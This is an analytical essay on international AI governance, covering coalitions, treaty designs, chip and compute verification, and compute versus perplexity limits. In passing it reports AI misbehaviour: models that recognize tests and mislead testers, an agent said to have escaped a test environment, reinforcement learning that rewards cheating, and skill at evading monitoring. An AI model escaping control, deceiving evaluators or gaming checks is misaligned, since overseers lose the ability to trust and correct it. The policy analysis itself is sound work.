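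Regional bodies have mostly written guidance. ASEAN published a voluntary guide for companies in 2024 and extended it to generative AI the next year. Its members then split over WAICO, which makes a common rule on Chinese models unlikely for now. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and in April 2025 African governments announced plans for a $60 billion AI fund. If the money arrives, it would strengthen their bargaining position more than another statement would, because a country with its own trained testers and computers can refuse a bad model.

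India and Brazil have worked together on AI mainly through BRICS, whose leaders issued a statement calling for access and respect for sovereignty but created no joint test. The Gulf states have contributed money. In February 2025 the United Arab Emirates and France announced a data center campus in France worth 30 to 50 billion euros. This is pooled computing power in a sense, but the two governments presented it as an investment and attached no public safety conditions.

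Canada and the EU may cooperate more closely. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) describes a proposal by Canadian foreign-policy experts for a "Middle Power Charter" between Canada and the EU, and wants it to cover AI. Such a charter would be easier to agree on than a deal with Kenya or Kazakhstan, but it would unite countries that already cooperate in the G7.

### Starting with the willing

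Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, considers worldwide agreement on threats, standards and enforcement unrealistic while governments distrust one another. He argues that lasting arrangements often begin locally and spread through overlapping coalitions as trust grows. Members need compatible procedures, which are easier to adopt than identical rules.

His own proposal is a registry of crisis plans. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, and the participants would practice their plans. They might also post bonds they would lose if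 they failed to act as promised.

Such a registry could help countries that build no frontier models. Suppose an AI agent is spreading through hospital computers in Norway and Finland. If Norway blocks the developer's service immediately while Finland waits for proof, the agent can keep operating from Finland. If both governments had filed plans, they would discover the mismatch in an exercise and could fix it without Washington's permission.

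Mengesha supports his argument with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players stopped contributing when they did not know how much damage would trigger a catastrophe. He thinks uncertainty about dangerous AI has the same effect. But a registry would remove only part of that uncertainty, because it would show governments how others plan to respond but not where the danger begins. He also concedes that participants might file impressive plans they could not carry out. He would accept that risk because members can start learning from an imperfect system now.

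His starting points include groups of AI laboratories and agreements between the United States and Britain, whereas a coalition of middle powers may contain no frontier developer. Its members could agree to a ceiling on training compute that none of them was close to reaching, but this would not slow frontier development. *The Closing Window* expects a workable system of restraint to rest on a deal between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies.

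Two arms treaties show when this objection holds. The 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines went ahead without the United States, Russia or China, but its members destroyed more than 50 million of their own mines. No nuclear-armed state joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, so its members had no warheads to give up. A middle-power pledge not to build superintelligence would be closer to the nuclear ban. Rules on testing and incidents are closer to the landmine treaty, because the members' own hospitals, banks and ministries use AI models.

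The landmine treaty also shows that countries can abandon such commitments. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia. Three of those five countries signed the September call on AI.

Britain has the next chance to widen the coalition. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the attempt but warns that Britain needs both countries on board. The G20 has already extended the OECD's broad AI principles to China and Russia. Mandatory testing would be much harder to extend, but Burnham could begin with the common format for test results that the Paris signatories promised. He would then be asking Washington and Beijing for changes in reporting before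 any changes to what they build.

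## Binding limits and how compliance would be checked

No government has signed an agreement that would stop a company from training a more capable model. Researchers have designed agreements that would do this, or at least put the largest training runs under inspection. These would work only if the United States and China could catch each other cheating, which gets harder as strong models need less computing power.

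### Four designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows two designs from nuclear law. One is an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The other is a chip agreement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under the NPT, most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian technology, while the five recognized nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament.

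Many scientists prefer red lines, a list of dangerous abilities or behaviors that no AI system may have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) goes furthest. Its draft treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely.

| | IAEA for AI | NPT for chips | Red lines | MIRI's draft treaty |
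|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The network of testing institutes, then the states at the AI summits | States whose AI rules the agency certifies | Ideally every state | The United States and China, then nearly everyone |
| Limit | Risk assessment and tests for runs above 10^26 operations | No imports of advanced chips without certification | Named abilities or behaviors | No training above 10^24 operations, approval needed above 10^22, no research toward superintelligence |
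| Inspection | Checks on national regulators, later audits of data centers | Chip registry and random audits | Tests of models | Monitoring of nearly all AI chips, interviews with researchers |
| Enforcement | Depends on the chip agreement | Loss of chip supplies | Left to negotiators | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Appeal to Washington and Beijing | Assurance that nobody is training in secret | Access to chips | Protection from harms that both fear | Survival, and joint control of the treaty |

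Belfield's agency would mostly supervise regulators. Each government would require its developers to give notice of very large training runs, protect their models from theft, report large data centers and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might later have to approve a run in advance, as they do for rocket launches. The agency would confirm that governments enforced these rules and help members share the benefits of AI. But the United States has no compulsory federal system for an agency to certify, and China is outside the network the agency would grow from.

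The chip agreement gives the agency a way to penalize states that fail certification, by barring them from importing advanced chips. Access to chips would probably be a weaker incentive for China to cooperate now than when Belfield wrote in September 2024, because Beijing has since turned away most of the H200s that Washington had licensed. The rule would also have to apply to the United States, but it is hard to imagine Taiwan, which supplies most of the country's advanced chips, refusing to sell them to its main protector.

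Red lines are the least demanding limits for governments to accept. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 wanted to rule out systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. Signatories of a public appeal launched at the UN in September 2025 asked governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. Governments have not done so, although none openly wants an AI that escapes its control.

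It is hard to tell when a developer is about to build a model with a forbidden ability. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce, and a model that recognizes a test can mislead the testers. Even the developer might discover the ability only after training the model. To stop a model before it becomes dangerous, a treaty needs to limit something inspectors can measure in advance, such as training compute.

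### The draft treaty against superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty would cap training compute at 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, open-weight models from 2025, took about four and five times as much, respectively. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute. A council that begins with only the United States and China would govern the treaty, and each country could also gather its own evidence about the other.

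Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The shared pools of chips that small states requested in Bridgetown would therefore need inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite access to computing for permitted uses as one reason for such states to join.

The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues include it because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. A single invention can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

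Critics worry that a government could use such monitoring to control its own citizens. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think racing is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give ten or fewer people unrivaled power. Their reply depends on how likely superintelligence is, because the surveillance would begin with the treaty, while the concentration of power might never happen.

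Scher and colleagues also concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, put commercial secrets at risk and hurt financial markets. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks, though a president who put the chance at one in a thousand would probably disagree. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as concern grows. The incident channel would fit that early stage.

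Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to members disrupting a forbidden project. MIRI's own study of deterrence found that sabotage mostly delays such projects. Delay would be more useful under this treaty, because inspectors would already control most chips and the violator would have trouble replacing its losses.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Both uranium and AI chips are scarce, physical and hard to make. Belfield finds the chip supply chain easier to control. Each item that nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies.

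The nuclear analogy is weaker on quantities. IAEA safeguards treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. If the amount needed fell to a sixth each year, about 4 kilograms would be enough after one year and 0.7 after two, and inspectors would have to detect ever smaller thefts. AI training has been growing more efficient at around that pace. Belfield assumed that progress would keep coming mostly from more computing power, and he warned that big gains in algorithms would weaken the case for the institutions he proposed.

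A thief can also make unlimited copies of a model's parameters, which is impossible with uranium. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early.

The NPT's rules on who must be inspected would also suit AI poorly. States without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, but the United States and China, as recognized nuclear powers, only volunteer some of their civilian sites. An AI treaty with the same rules would leave the two leading AI developers almost free of inspection.

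US-Russian arms control is a better precedent. Under the New START treaty of 2010, every missile carried a unique identifier, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. A chip registry would apply the same idea to far more items. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while the world has about 20 million frontier AI chips. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026, so good inspection rules do not protect an agreement when political relations break down.

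### Verification, step by step

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs for inspectors: confirming that a state has described its known data centers honestly, and looking for computing it has not declared. The paper considers rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Checking compliance would start with counting chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and judges that governments could already track new chips, because so few companies can make them. A registry could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center. It would reveal how much computing power each country had, possibly including that of its armed forces. China would also have to admit inspectors to the factories that supply Huawei.

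Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. It found the data centers that hold 15 percent of the total, but it looked only for large ones and used public sources, so governments with intelligence agencies and legal powers should be able to find more.

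Satellites can now detect large data centers, mainly by their cooling equipment, and satellite monitoring exposes little that a rival cannot already see. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

At a known site, inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers and confirm that machines are switched off. They can start with existing technology, but their visits would reveal how a company arranges and protects its equipment. American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors, and might accept neutral ones more readily.

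Measuring a company's power use can show when and how hard its chips are working, and perhaps whether they are being used to train a model or answer users, but it reveals very little about the models themselves. Researchers have told different kinds of work apart, but not when someone was trying to fool them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a case in which disguising a training run would double the time or the number of chips it needed. A determined state might accept the delay or use the extra chips.

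Devices that record the traffic between chips would give inspectors more detail. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add them to existing machines, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. The traffic can contain trade secrets, so both countries would have to check that the devices reported only what the treaty allowed.

Checking a declared training run means repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model as training proceeds, and an inspector reruns the steps between two copies to see whether the results match. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations has 100,000 short segments and the developer has falsified 5 percent of them. An inspector who repeats 60 segments chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one falsified segment. At 4×10^14 operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in training, 1,000 chips could rerun the 60 segments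 in under two days.

This check exposes the developer's most valuable secrets, because the rerun needs its code, data and model. Baker and colleagues propose doing the rerun on small clusters that both sides guard, and releasing only the verdict. Nobody has built such clusters for a treaty, and researchers still need ways to detect programs designed to pass the check dishonestly. A rerun also cannot detect a training run that the developer never declared, so inspectors would compare the declared work with the power readings to look for undeclared computation.

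On-chip mechanisms could eventually be the most precise way to check compliance. A chip could keep a protected record of its work and let inspectors confirm facts about that work without seeing the model. Some of the necessary security features are already common. But China would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Baker and colleagues list severe unsolved security problems, and some older chips might need replacing.

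Checking compliance through whistleblowers, interviews and spies requires no new technology. If 200 people work on a secret project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people it falls to 18 percent, so informants help least against small projects. A government that punishes informants severely would lower both figures. Interviews may expose unrelated trade secrets. A state that uses intelligence to accuse a rival may have to reveal its sources or ask others to take its word.

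A ban on research would depend heavily on such human sources, since a researcher can develop an idea with far fewer chips than it takes to train a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring the organizations and chips that states declare. It ranks them by informal judgment, without field tests.

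If the two countries signed a treaty now, they would have to rely mainly on satellites, production records, visiting inspectors and informants to check compliance. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical monitoring of chips until engineers make substantial progress. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden data centers would fail first, because a lower compute limit brings smaller and more numerous buildings under suspicion.

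### How long a compute ceiling would last

At 4×10^14 operations a second each, 30,000 chips perform 1.2×10^19 operations a second and need about 96 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. If that pace continues, a year later the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 16 days.

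| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations now | Same ability after one year | Same ability after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 96 days | 16 days | 3 days |
| 10,000, near the limit for satellites | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 16 months | 80 days |

Shorter training runs are harder for inspectors to catch. If inspectors visit a site every 90 days, a 96-day run will always be under way during at least one visit. A 16-day run that starts at a random time has only an 18 percent chance of overlapping with a visit, and a cheat who knows the schedule can fit the run between visits. To catch a cheat before it gained a decisive lead, inspectors would have to come unannounced or leave monitoring equipment at the site.

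A fixed limit therefore becomes looser every year. With sixfold yearly gains, negotiators would have to cut a 10^26 limit to about 1.7×10^25 after one year and 2.8×10^24 after two to hold ability constant. MIRI's lower limit of 10^24 operations would only delay the problem. A run of that size would match today's 10^26 run in about two and a half years, or in about four at the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use.

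The draft's exemption would let small clusters train models above the approval threshold outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s could already pass that threshold, 10^22 operations, in 18 days. They would need five years to perform 10^24 operations, but if training efficiency tripled each year, after two years they could match the ability of such a run in 200 days. With sixfold annual gains, they would need 50 days. Inspectors would have to trust small operators to ask permission, or monitor many more of them.

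Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 made the problem more immediate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Belfield had treated 10^26 as larger than any training run yet carried out, and thought a run of 2×10^29 might be possible by 2030. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26 to identify frontier models. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25. At sixfold annual gains, that reduction would offset about 15 months of progress.

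Users of the forum LessWrong disagreed about what this meant for treaties. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for plans that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models may not include the strongest ones, which may have used several times as much compute. If he is right, a 10^26 ceiling would still have caught the most capable models of 2026, but would be less likely to catch equally capable models a year or two later.

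Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it to run experiments and produce training data. A limit on a country's total stock of chips could therefore slow progress even where a limit on individual runs did not. But it would also restrict ordinary commercial use, which would make it much harder to negotiate.

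### Limiting capability instead

Some company leaders now want to limit what models can do, regardless of how much computing power they use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that racing forward whatever the consequences "seems absurd" once one accepts the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he proposed limits for the whole industry in November.

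On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. The two men did say that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment.

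The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

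A perplexity limit avoids the main weakness of a compute ceiling, because a model that reaches the limit after 16 days of training counts the same as one that needed 96. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a researcher in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency seems to drive so much of the progress. Inspectors could also measure perplexity before the later stages of training make a model more dangerous.

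In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but raised three objections. The first is that loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's figures with scores on a broad capability index that Anthropic maintains.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
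| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss such advances.

Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the measure with almost no harm to their business. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer could make its figure look worse while selling an equally good product. The developer could lower its score on a broad test of the finished model only by making the product worse or lying.

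His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the best at detecting that it was in a test. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which the cap would restrict. He also concedes that stronger pretraining may let a model do more reasoning that its overseers cannot read.

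Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share several of these concerns but still favor a limit. They think outside auditors would notice blatant manipulation and could improve the rule over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. A developer that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the research, could then jump ahead quickly. They would prefer to limit that research too, which would raise the same surveillance problem as MIRI's treaty.

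Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could test models that the public never sees, which matters because Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for its best released model. Four measures would be harder to manipulate than one but would give two rival governments more to dispute.

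A cap at today's frontier would stop American companies before Chinese ones. Chinese developers could keep improving for about seven months before reaching it, based on Epoch AI's estimate of their average lag. Beijing would therefore have more reason to accept the cap than Washington. A higher cap would give American companies less to lose at the start, but it would also allow both countries to build more dangerous models.

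A perplexity limit would still require a search for hidden data centers, because inspectors can test only the models they know about. Measuring perplexity is easier to arrange. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could readily assemble a common set of texts for testing every company's models. The set would have to balance English and Chinese, since a model trained mostly on one language will predict the other less well. Even before a limit was agreed, a body that both governments accepted could keep the texts secret and ask developers in both countries to submit their models.
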